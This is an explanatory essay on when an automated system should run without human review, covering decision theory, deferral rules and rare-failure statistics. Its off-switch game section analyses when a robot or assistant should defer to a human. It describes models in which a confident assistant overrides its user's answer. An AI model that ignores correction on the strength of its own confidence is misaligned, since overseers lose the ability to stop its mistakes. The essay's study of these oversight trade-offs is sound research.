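# Should a More Accurate Automated System Be Preferred to One with a Human in the Loop?

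## The choice, and what "more accurate" means

Automated systems read medical scans, score loan applications, sort job candidates and drive cars. On some tasks, a system working alone now scores higher than people using the same system. The commentary *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes this result in tests of complex medical reasoning. An organisation that runs such a system has to decide whether people should still make or approve the decisions. Keeping them involved costs money and takes time, and if the test scores are right, it also loses some accuracy. When do these drawbacks justify removing them?

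Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), posed a version of this choice on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He asked readers to suppose that they had cancer and were choosing between a "black box" AI surgeon that could not explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" Most replies were against the AI surgeon, according to the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021).

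In Hinton's example, the AI surgeon cures 900 of every 1,000 patients and the human surgeon cures 800. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay critical of the tweet, concedes that the AI should be chosen if these overall rates are all anyone can find out. The objections concern the many other things one could find out.

### What the surgeon question leaves out

Baeza-Yates objected that no rational person would decide on an average without knowing its origin. The gap between the 90% and 80% cure rates could come entirely from which patients each surgeon treated. Suppose the AI and the human each cure 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. If seven in eight of the AI's patients were easy cases, its cure rate would be 90%. If only five in eight of the human's patients were easy cases, the human's rate would be 80%. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* points out that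 some surgical teams pick easier cases and others specialise in the hardest, so something like this could happen in practice. A trial that assigned patients to the two surgeons at random would largely settle whether the gap reflects skill, but Hinton mentioned no trial.

His figures are also better than those available for most real decisions, because they measure cures, which patients care about. Medical AI is usually scored on test results, such as how often its diagnosis was correct, and a better diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it and the action works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) stresses this gap between technical accuracy and patients' health, which also depends on how doctors respond to the output, what insurers pay for and many other factors outside the model. For example, Narang (2026) notes that language models had diagnosed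 well on real clinical data, but that emergency-room decisions are often about who needs care first, where to send the patient and what to do immediately.

Both cure rates are averages, so they may not hold for a particular patient. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, replied to Hinton by asking about the 10% whom the AI fails. If its training data contained too many white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients, and so "it matters who 'you' are in this hypothetical". A patient from a group the AI serves badly could do better with the 80% surgeon, although human surgeons may have learned from the same skewed experience and may fail the same patients. The human figure also covers many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90%.

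The value of the human surgeon also depends on whether the two surgeons fail on the same patients, which their cure rates don't show. If the human would also fail every patient the AI fails, nobody gains from the human surgeon, and the best achievable cure rate is 90%. If the failures are independent, both surgeons fail on only 2% of patients (10% of 20%), and a hospital that could tell in advance which surgeon suited which patient would cure 98%. If the failures never overlapped, it would cure everyone. But the hospital cannot use the difference without some sign of which cases will go wrong. The AI's failures may be easier to predict, because every copy is in effect the same surgeon and its failures accumulate in one record, while each human team has few failures to learn from. However, identical copies also share their faults.

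A cure rate also counts all failures equally. It doesn't distinguish a cancer that returns after five years from a death during a routine operation, or show whether anyone could have stopped the error halfway through.

This last omission arises because Hinton offered only a machine alone or a human alone. Baeza-Yates called that a misleading dichotomy because he would rather have a human surgeon supported by AI. Hinton's own views have moved in that direction, at least for radiology. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but he has since admitted, as The Decoder reported, that he spoke too soon and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. In August 2026, American medicine was divided over whether physicians using AI give better care than AI alone. The JAMA article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argued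 that AI alone is likely to give better care, while the American Medical Association's chief executive insisted that physicians have to stay in the loop, as Axios reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

The black box matters less here than the replies to Hinton might suggest. Surgeons' brains are black boxes as well, and a surgeon who explains a decision afterwards is reporting what he thinks his reasons were. (Whether doctors should accept a less accurate model because they can read it is a dispute of its own, in which the philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" and Hatherley and colleagues turned the charge round.)

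Hinton's final question was about a ban, and a patient can prefer the human surgeon without wanting the AI one banned. Baeza-Yates thought the AI surgeon should probably be legal, under strict rules about training data and testing, with warnings about unsuitable patients, such as those taking medicines. He also saw a problem that cure rates don't measure. AI surgeons learn from excellent human surgeons, who become excellent partly by operating on standard cases, including some the AI would have handled better. If the AI gets every case it would handle better today, fewer people may be able to teach or correct it later.

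### Who approves, who watches and who corrects

With a *human in the loop*, a person makes or approves each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches the system run and can step in, but does not approve each decision. In a *fully automated* system, each decision takes effect without a person approving it, whether or not somebody is watching.

The loop vocabulary has long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that can use force only on a human command, robots that a supervising operator can override, and "out-of-the-loop" robots that act without human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) describes much the same general usage today.

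Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop works as a gate, since no decision is made without their approval, while a person on the loop works as a switch that can interrupt a process already running. If the operator falls asleep, the system does nothing under the approval rule but carries out every action under the veto rule. A widely used scale of automation levels can make this difference look like one small increment among several, from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the human has a limited time to veto".

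A mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if they sign routinely, without examining the output. Baum and Laux say that being in the right position in the process is not enough, because a reviewer also needs the information, ability and authority to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, goes further. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that Durham police deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. Human Rights Watch had reasoned the same way about weapons, classing those under very limited supervision with those under none.

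The label "human in the loop" can also understate the human's role. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop or AI-in-the-Loop?*, argue that in many systems described this way the human is in charge and the AI helps, yet evaluations still concentrate on the AI's part. A comparison of "the AI" with "the AI plus a human" should therefore describe what the human did, such as whether they read a scan before consulting the AI or clicked through its conclusions at the end of a shift.

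All of this concerns single decisions. People can also correct the system as a whole, by studying its record and then changing, restricting or withdrawing it. This *system-level correction* does not require case-by-case review. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No driver could review that decision in time, but people can still adjust how sensitive the braking is and at what distance it starts. Periodic audits of a system's logs also allow this kind of correction.

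The reverse is just as possible. A bank's loan officers might overturn the system's bad refusals one at a time, while nobody counts the overturned cases or reports them to the people who maintain the model. Each careful officer would help a few applicants, but the model's fault would remain. Studying the record is not enough either if the people who study it cannot change the system. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

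People can keep some control over an automated system without approving each decision, and having someone approve each one does not guarantee much control. Reviewing decisions beforehand and auditing them afterwards also protect different people. A reviewer who stops a wrong operation protects the patient who was about to have it. An audit that finds the error a month later can protect only later patients, and only if somebody recognised it as an error.

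### Accuracy in 10,000 cases

*Measured accuracy* is the share of cases a system got right in a particular test or period of use. It is a poor guide for rare dangers.

If 100 of 10,000 scans show a dangerous tumour, the *base rate*, meaning how common the danger is across all cases, is 1%. A system that never flags anything would be right about the 9,900 harmless scans and wrong about the other 100. It would be 99% accurate but worthless, because it would miss every tumour.

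A detector might instead catch 90 of the 100 dangerous cases and raise 198 *false alarms*, which are flags on harmless cases. Its *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous cases it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, is 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. It is right in 9,792 of the 10,000 cases, so its accuracy is 97.9%. That is lower than the 99% accuracy of the system that does nothing, which catches none of the dangerous cases.

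The reason is in the formula that ties the terms together:

accuracy = (base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × specificity)

At a base rate of 1%, accuracy gives sensitivity a weight of 1% and specificity a weight of 99%. If the detector stopped finding any tumours, a rise in specificity of less than one percentage point would restore its accuracy. Accuracy treats a missed tumour and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. Anyone who thinks a missed tumour is more than 2.2 times as bad (198 false alarms divided by 90 tumours caught) should prefer the detector to a system that never reports a tumour.

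The base rate also determines how likely a flag is to be correct. Of the detector's 288 flags, 90 are correct, a little under a third. If only 10 cases in 10,000 were dangerous, the same detector, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would catch about 9 of them and raise roughly 200 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in twenty would then be correct, so nearly every flag a reviewer saw would be a false alarm, even though the detector was no worse than before.

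Two invented reviewers show how adding a person could change the results for the original 10,000 cases. A cautious reviewer reads every case, finds 5 of the 10 dangers the detector missed, and raises 100 extra false alarms. A brisk reviewer looks only at the flagged cases and clears 190 of the 198 false alarms, but also mistakenly clears 15 of the real dangers.

| Arrangement | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
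|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that flags nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Detector alone | 90 | 10 | 198 | 97.9% |
| Detector with cautious reviewer | 95 | 5 | 298 | 97.0% |
| Detector with brisk reviewer | 75 | 25 | 8 | 99.7% |

A hospital that chose by accuracy would dismiss the cautious reviewer, who halved the number of missed dangers, and keep the brisk one, who more than doubled it. Real reviewers may resemble either of them, or neither. We can't tell which from accuracy, because the machine alone could be slightly more accurate whether the human prevents the worst errors or adds to them.

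Whether the more accurate system should run without people approving its decisions therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether anybody knows how often it makes rare but serious mistakes. The table sets the number of missed dangers at 10. In a working clinic, those 10 cases would be among the 9,712 that the detector passed as harmless, and somebody would have to recheck about 970 cases to find each one. Some failures are far rarer. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 50,000 cases, a test on 10,000 will usually not include one.

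The other question is whether the human changes that rate. Answering it requires counting serious failures on comparable cases with and without the human, including any failures the human introduced.

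## Decision theory: when lower accuracy can be the better choice

A slightly less accurate arrangement can be the better one if it causes fewer disasters. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, makes this precise with *expected loss*, which is the harm from each kind of error multiplied by its probability, added up over all kinds of error.

### The break-even rate

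Call the fully automated system A and the arrangement with a human in the loop H. They make ordinary errors at rates eA and eH per decision, and each of these errors costs c. They make catastrophic errors at the much lower rates qA and qH, and each of these costs C. H also has to pay for review, at r per decision. So:

expected cost of A = (eA × c) + (qA × C)

expected cost of H = (eH × c) + (qH × C) + r

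H is therefore better when

(qA − qH) × C > ((eH − eA) × c) + r

The left side is the catastrophic harm that the human prevents, minus any that the human causes. The right side is the harm from the extra ordinary errors that come with having a human in the loop, plus the cost of reviewers' time.

Suppose an automated system (A) gets 1% of decisions wrong and a system with a human in the loop (H) gets 1.5% wrong. An ordinary error does 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe does 100,000, and review is free. Over 20 million decisions, H makes 100,000 more ordinary errors than A, which together do as much harm as one catastrophe. H is better if it prevents more than one catastrophe per 20 million decisions.

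The result depends heavily on the assumption that review is free. If checking a decision costs a tenth as much as an ordinary error, H has to prevent about one catastrophe in every 950,000 decisions to break even. If a check costs as much as an ordinary error, H has to prevent about one in every 100,000. In many organisations, the reviewers' time will probably cost more than the loss of half a percentage point of accuracy.

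A reviewer's benefit is also limited, because they can't prevent more catastrophes than the machine would have caused. If A's catastrophe rate is already below the break-even rate, the drawbacks of adding even a perfect reviewer outweigh the benefits.

### When one side improves

These rates are fixed, but people learn and developers update their models. Suppose A's ordinary error rate stays at 1%, while H's starts at 1.5% and falls by a tenth each period. With 10,000 decisions per period, the errors are:

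| Period | H's errors | A's errors | H's total so far | A's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 4 | 109 | 100 | 516 | 400 |
| 5 | 98 | 100 | 614 | 500 |
| 9 | 65 | 100 | 919 | 900 |
| 10 | 58 | 100 | 977 | 1,000 |

H makes fewer errors per period from the fifth period onward, and fewer in total from the tenth. An organisation that expects to replace both arrangements after eight periods would therefore have more errors in total if it chose H.

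If A's errors also fall by a tenth each period, H always makes one and a half times as many errors as A. If A's errors fall by only 5% each period, H makes fewer errors than A from the ninth period, but its total is lower only from the twenty-second. The case for H therefore depends on how much faster it improves than A. The 10% figure is invented, so an organisation would want several periods of its own error counts before relying on any rate of improvement.

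H's errors might fall if reviewers find out how their decisions turned out. But a loan officer never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, so she has little chance of getting better at refusals. H's errors might also rise if reviewers lose skill by relying on AI. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people who rely on AI and gradually lose the capacity to handle unfamiliar problems. In the model, private users adopt more AI than is best for society because they give too little weight to that loss. This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast skills decline.

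A's error rate might stay at 1% if its developer freezes it, perhaps because a licence covers only the tested version, or if its remaining errors come from information it never receives. A might improve as fast as H, or faster, if its developer retrains it on the results of many copies. Reviewers who work with the same model would share some of that gain, so an assumption that A improves and H doesn't would also need an explanation.

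Even a reliable forecast that H will overtake A justifies accepting H's early errors only if H has to be in use to improve, or if the organisation couldn't easily switch from A to H later. If H would improve anyway, through better training or better screens, the organisation could run A for four periods and bring the people back in the fifth.

### The value of keeping the choice reversible

Switching back to human review may well be hard, since reviewers find other jobs and nobody trains their successors. Economists studied the general problem using the example of wild land, which a developer can build on later but cannot easily restore. The founding papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information may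 arrive later, the reversible choice has an extra benefit that a comparison of average outcomes leaves out.

Suppose that dismissing a review team would save £1 million a year. There is a 10% chance that the automated system has a hidden fault that would cost £8 million a year if the reviewers were not there to stop it. The expected loss from dismissing them is £0.8 million a year, so dismissal seems to gain £0.2 million a year, or £0.4 million over two years.

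Suppose a year of study would reveal whether the fault exists. If the organisation keeps the team for that year, it saves nothing at first. It then dismisses the team only if there is no fault, which has a 90% chance, so its expected gain is £0.9 million. Waiting a year without the study would be worth only £0.2 million. The £0.7 million difference is the *option value*, the gain from being able to learn before committing. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) point out in *Option Value* that this gain doesn't depend on disliking risk.

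The case for keeping the reviewers depends on their being hard to replace. If the organisation could rehire them at no cost, it should dismiss them now and bring them back if the fault appeared, for an expected gain of £1.1 million. Immediate dismissal is still the better choice as long as rehiring would cost less than £2 million.

Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example with larger stakes. A remote part of Mexico contained a wild relative of corn that might let breeders produce a perennial crop. On their assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value was still $328 million, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits",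 which are then weighed against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be justified.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something while waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, contrast research on wild plants, which can continue while the land is untouched, with the search for offshore oil, which requires drilling exploratory wells. If information comes only from acting, the case for some action is stronger. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if AI's harms show up only in real use and adoption is reversible, even a regulator who expects a net loss at first can be right to adopt quickly. In the example above, if the chance of a fault rises to 20% and rehiring is free, dismissing the team now has an expected loss of £0.6 million in the first year but an expected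 gain of £0.8 million in the second, because the organisation will know by then whether to continue.

Removing reviewers combines the two cases. An organisation can record what a system would have decided while people still make the decisions, which reveals many of the system's errors at little risk, but not how fraudsters would behave once they knew that nobody was checking.

Expanding automation in stages is a natural compromise. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best for society when society can learn about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and the passage of time, and for a firm that doesn't bear all the harm it causes and so in effect puts too small a C into the inequality. They propose that the regulator cap how far the firm can expand in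 each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. This gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants.

### The off-switch game

A similar calculation applies to single decisions, where a system can either act or ask first. The best-known model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a range of possible values with a probability for each. It moves first and has three choices:

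- It can act at once, and the human gets U.
- It can switch itself off, and the human gets 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. If the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

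*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a digital assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks her first, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

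If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is better only if the interruption itself reduces the value to her by less than 0.5.

Human mistakes can also cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, with the same probability whether or not she would like the hotel. Neth calculates that in the 90% case the assistant should stop asking once that probability exceeds about 1.2%. For the original range, where the assistant is much less sure, the threshold is about 31%. So whether a fallible person should have the final word depends on how unsure the assistant is.

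Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for when the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve:

gain from asking = (variance of the estimate × responsiveness of the human) − (size of the average estimate × chance of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human becomes to allow an action as its true value rises. If the human pressed the switch at random, responsiveness would be zero, and asking the human could only lose value. One example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and whether the toddler pressed an off switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

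Their model of human error favors reviewers in the cases that matter most, because it assumes that people err less as the stakes rise. The probability that a person allows an action is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's utility to that person and β measures how error-prone they are. With β at 10, a person would allow an action with a utility of −10 about 27% of the time, but one with a utility of −100 only about once in 22,000 times. A reviewer can be that reliable only if they can tell beforehand that an action would be disastrous.

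Information matters as well as judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one of two operating systems. The assistant knows which system the code is for, and the human knows which one the computer runs. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code. It is 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code for the newer system, which could crash the computer, and runs code for the older system without asking, since a mismatch there does little harm. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine never needs to ask if it already has all the relevant information the human has. A reviewer who sees only the system's own input therefore has to contribute something other than information, such as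 better judgement about what the input means.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot which treats a person's orders as evidence of what they want, and then decides for itself, does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys, provided its model of the person is right. It does better when the person makes mistakes. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, obedience can be better. Neth makes the same point. If Alice's answers were wrong 2% of the time, the confident assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. That's sensible if its 90% confidence is justified, but a mistaken system could be just as confident, and people want an off switch largely to protect against such mistakes.

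### Automating only the confident cases

An organisation can let the system decide the cases it is likely to get right and send only the rest to people.

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule, called the *reject rule*, in 1957 and 1970 for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers. If declining is one-fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that using Chow's rule amounts to assuming that whoever takes the declined cases always gets them right.

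*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption. It considers software that reads financial documents, and asks when a person should check an entry. Let s be the probability that the software is right, h the probability that the entry is still wrong after review, k the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile when

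s < 1 − h − (k / L)

If reviewers leave 2% of entries wrong and an error costs 20 times as much as a check, they should check every entry that the software is less than 93% likely to get right. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a check, the threshold rises to 97.9%. It can never go above 98%, however much an error costs, because above 98% the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the software.

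Sorting cases this way can be more accurate than either A or H. Suppose A makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and 60 of them are among the 1,000 cases where it is least confident. If people take over those 1,000 cases and get 30 wrong, the total falls to 70, compared with 100 for A alone and 150 for H reviewing everything. But those cases may also be hard for people. If people get 80 of them wrong, the total is 120, which is worse than A alone.

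*Learning to defer* methods train the sorting rule on people's past decisions as well as the machine's. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that when all errors are equally serious, the ideal rule follows whichever of the machine or the person is more likely to be right on a case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) surveys later versions, which allow for errors that differ in seriousness and for experts with limited time.

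Handing over a case completely can still waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an artificial task in which the machine sees one clue and the human sees another. If there were four equally likely answers and each clue ruled out two, the machine and the human would each be right half the time alone, but using both clues, they would always be right. With deferral, only one of them would decide, so accuracy would stay at 50%.

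A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can tell which cases need human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. For an organisation paying reviewers, the difference in review would probably matter more than the accuracy gap.

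All these rules are weak against confident mistakes, because no person ever sees them. The thresholds also become hard to use when losses are very large. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100,000, a check means a loss of 0.1, and a reviewer catches half of all catastrophes, then a person should review any case whose risk of catastrophe is above one in 500,000. Few systems could reliably distinguish that risk from one a tenth as large. It would be safer to send some cases to a person because of what is at stake, such as very large payments or actions that nobody can undo, even when the system is confident.

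### Could a tiny chance of disaster justify any safeguard?

In the first example, a human who prevents slightly more than one catastrophe in 20 million decisions is worth having. A sceptic could object that the same reasoning can justify any safeguard, because anyone can imagine a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs the safeguard's drawbacks. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet in return for an unlikely but enormous reward.

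In the inequality, C is multiplied by the difference between the two catastrophe rates, so a disaster that the reviewer would also miss adds nothing to the case for review, however terrible it is. Someone who proposes a reviewer therefore has to say what the reviewer would see or know that would lead them to stop the disaster.

The difference can also be negative. If reviewers prevent one catastrophe in every 10 million decisions but cause one in every 8 million by overruling the system when it was right, they do net harm, and that harm grows with C. Anyone who takes a one-in-20-million benefit seriously has to take a one-in-20-million harm equally seriously. Human review should also be compared with other safeguards, not only with having no safeguard. For example, a fixed limit on the size of automatic payments might prevent the same loss for much less money.

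The sceptic is still right that a defender of human review could assert a difference as small as one in 20 million without much fear of refutation, because confirming it directly would take an impractical number of trials. It is easier to estimate the share of serious errors that reviewers catch, for instance by planting some among their cases. If they catch 40% and cause none, then in the original example A's own catastrophe rate has to exceed one in 8 million for review to be the better choice. Near misses or known faults may provide evidence about that rate. If there is no such evidence and nobody can describe how the disaster would happen, the large C shouldn't decide the matter.

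### When nobody knows the probabilities

Often the honest estimate of a catastrophe rate is a wide range. Economists call this *ambiguity*, as distinct from a risk with known odds.

One approach is to average over the range. Suppose a hospital is 90% sure that its reviewers prevent no catastrophes and 10% sure that they prevent one per million decisions. The average is one per 10 million, twice the break-even rate in the free-review example, so the hospital should keep the reviewers even though they probably prevent no catastrophes.

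Another approach gives extra weight to the worst plausible case, which can reverse the choice. Suppose H has a long record and a well-established catastrophe rate of one in 10 million. A is new, and its rate could be anywhere from zero to one in 5 million. At the middle of that range, A's catastrophe rate equals H's, but A makes fewer ordinary errors, so its expected cost per million decisions is 20,000, against 25,000 for H. At the top of the range, A's expected cost would be 30,000, so a cautious decision-maker would choose H.

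This kind of caution favours whichever arrangement has the better-known record, which isn't always the one with people in it. A hospital may know a lot about how its doctors perform alone but very little about how they perform when approving a machine's suggestions 200 times a day. If so, H's range should be wide as well, and comparing the machine's worst case with the reviewers' average would be a mistake.

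Neth notes that this kind of caution, an aversion to ambiguity, can also lead people to avoid information, even when it is free. A rule that led a hospital to refuse a harmless trial of A would be hard to defend, because the trial might narrow the range that caused the worry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that waiting can be useful even when nobody knows the odds, but only if the odds may become clearer in the meantime.

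## Statistics: how rare failure rates are estimated

The break-even rate is useful only if we know roughly how often the automated system fails catastrophically. The obvious way to estimate this is to run the system and count the failures, which takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the other cases. The probability that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean test, p could still be fairly large, but not so large that a clean test would have been very unlikely. Setting the limit at a 5% chance gives

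(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate fewer than one in 20 such sets of trials would have no failures. This is called the *rule of three*.

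After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a safety evaluation in which an AI model showed no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a rate of one in 930 runs.

If review is free, the break-even catastrophe rate is one in 20 million, and showing by testing alone that a system's rate is lower takes 60 million trials without a failure. Where review is expensive, the break-even rate is higher and fewer trials are needed: 2.85 million for a rate of one in 950,000, and 300,000 for one in 100,000. The organisations that would save the most by removing reviewers therefore need the fewest trials. A single failure during the test raises each requirement by more than half, because the upper limit on the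 rate is then about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

The trials also have to be independent, which is doubtful for copies of one program. In a *common-mode failure*, one fault makes many copies of a system fail at once. If 10,000 delivery robots run for a day without trouble, their operator has 10,000 robot-days of evidence about faults that occur at random, but only one day of evidence about a fault that depends on the date.

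### Comparing two systems

The headline gap in accuracy is easier to establish, but it still takes thousands of cases. Suppose one system is right 99.0% of the time and another 98.5%. Researchers usually want a test with no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is the test's *power*. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed per system is about

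n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. In this example, n is about 7,700. With only 1,000 cases each, the systems would make about 10 and 15 errors, and two equally good systems would differ by five or more errors about a third of the time.

Running both systems on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong show which is better. If the weaker system fails on every case that the stronger one fails on, about 1,600 shared cases are enough. If their errors are unrelated, sharing the cases barely reduces the number needed.

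It is hard to measure directly whether reviewers prevent disasters. Suppose the automated system causes one catastrophe per million decisions, and reviewers would prevent half of them. By the same formula, detecting that difference would take about 47 million decisions with reviewers and another 47 million without. Few organisations could run such a trial, and one that did would cause about 70 catastrophes.

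### How many miles would a driverless car need?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND did these calculations for driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any test fleet Kalra and Paddock knew of, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

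That assumes a perfect record. Other questions take many more miles:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
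| Rate below the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If driverless cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it.

The times depend on fleet size. At the same speeds, 100,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in five days and 11 billion in about six months. But a company with 100,000 driverless cars on public roads has already decided to deploy them, and the test was supposed to inform that decision.

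A regulator could also require only that the cars be no more than slightly worse than people. Kalra and Paddock note that showing this may take fewer miles if the cars are in fact better. By their formula, if the cars are 20% safer and the regulator would tolerate a failure rate 10% above the human one, the requirement falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion.

### Software that must almost never fail

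Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier. A frequently quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is reasonable because, even at that rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

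In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

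Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward doesn't avoid the need for lengthy testing, because common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. Butler and Finelli made such a projection for a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed its bugs. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

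Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. For very reliable software, testing can't establish that failures are independent, because joint failures are too rare to observe. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

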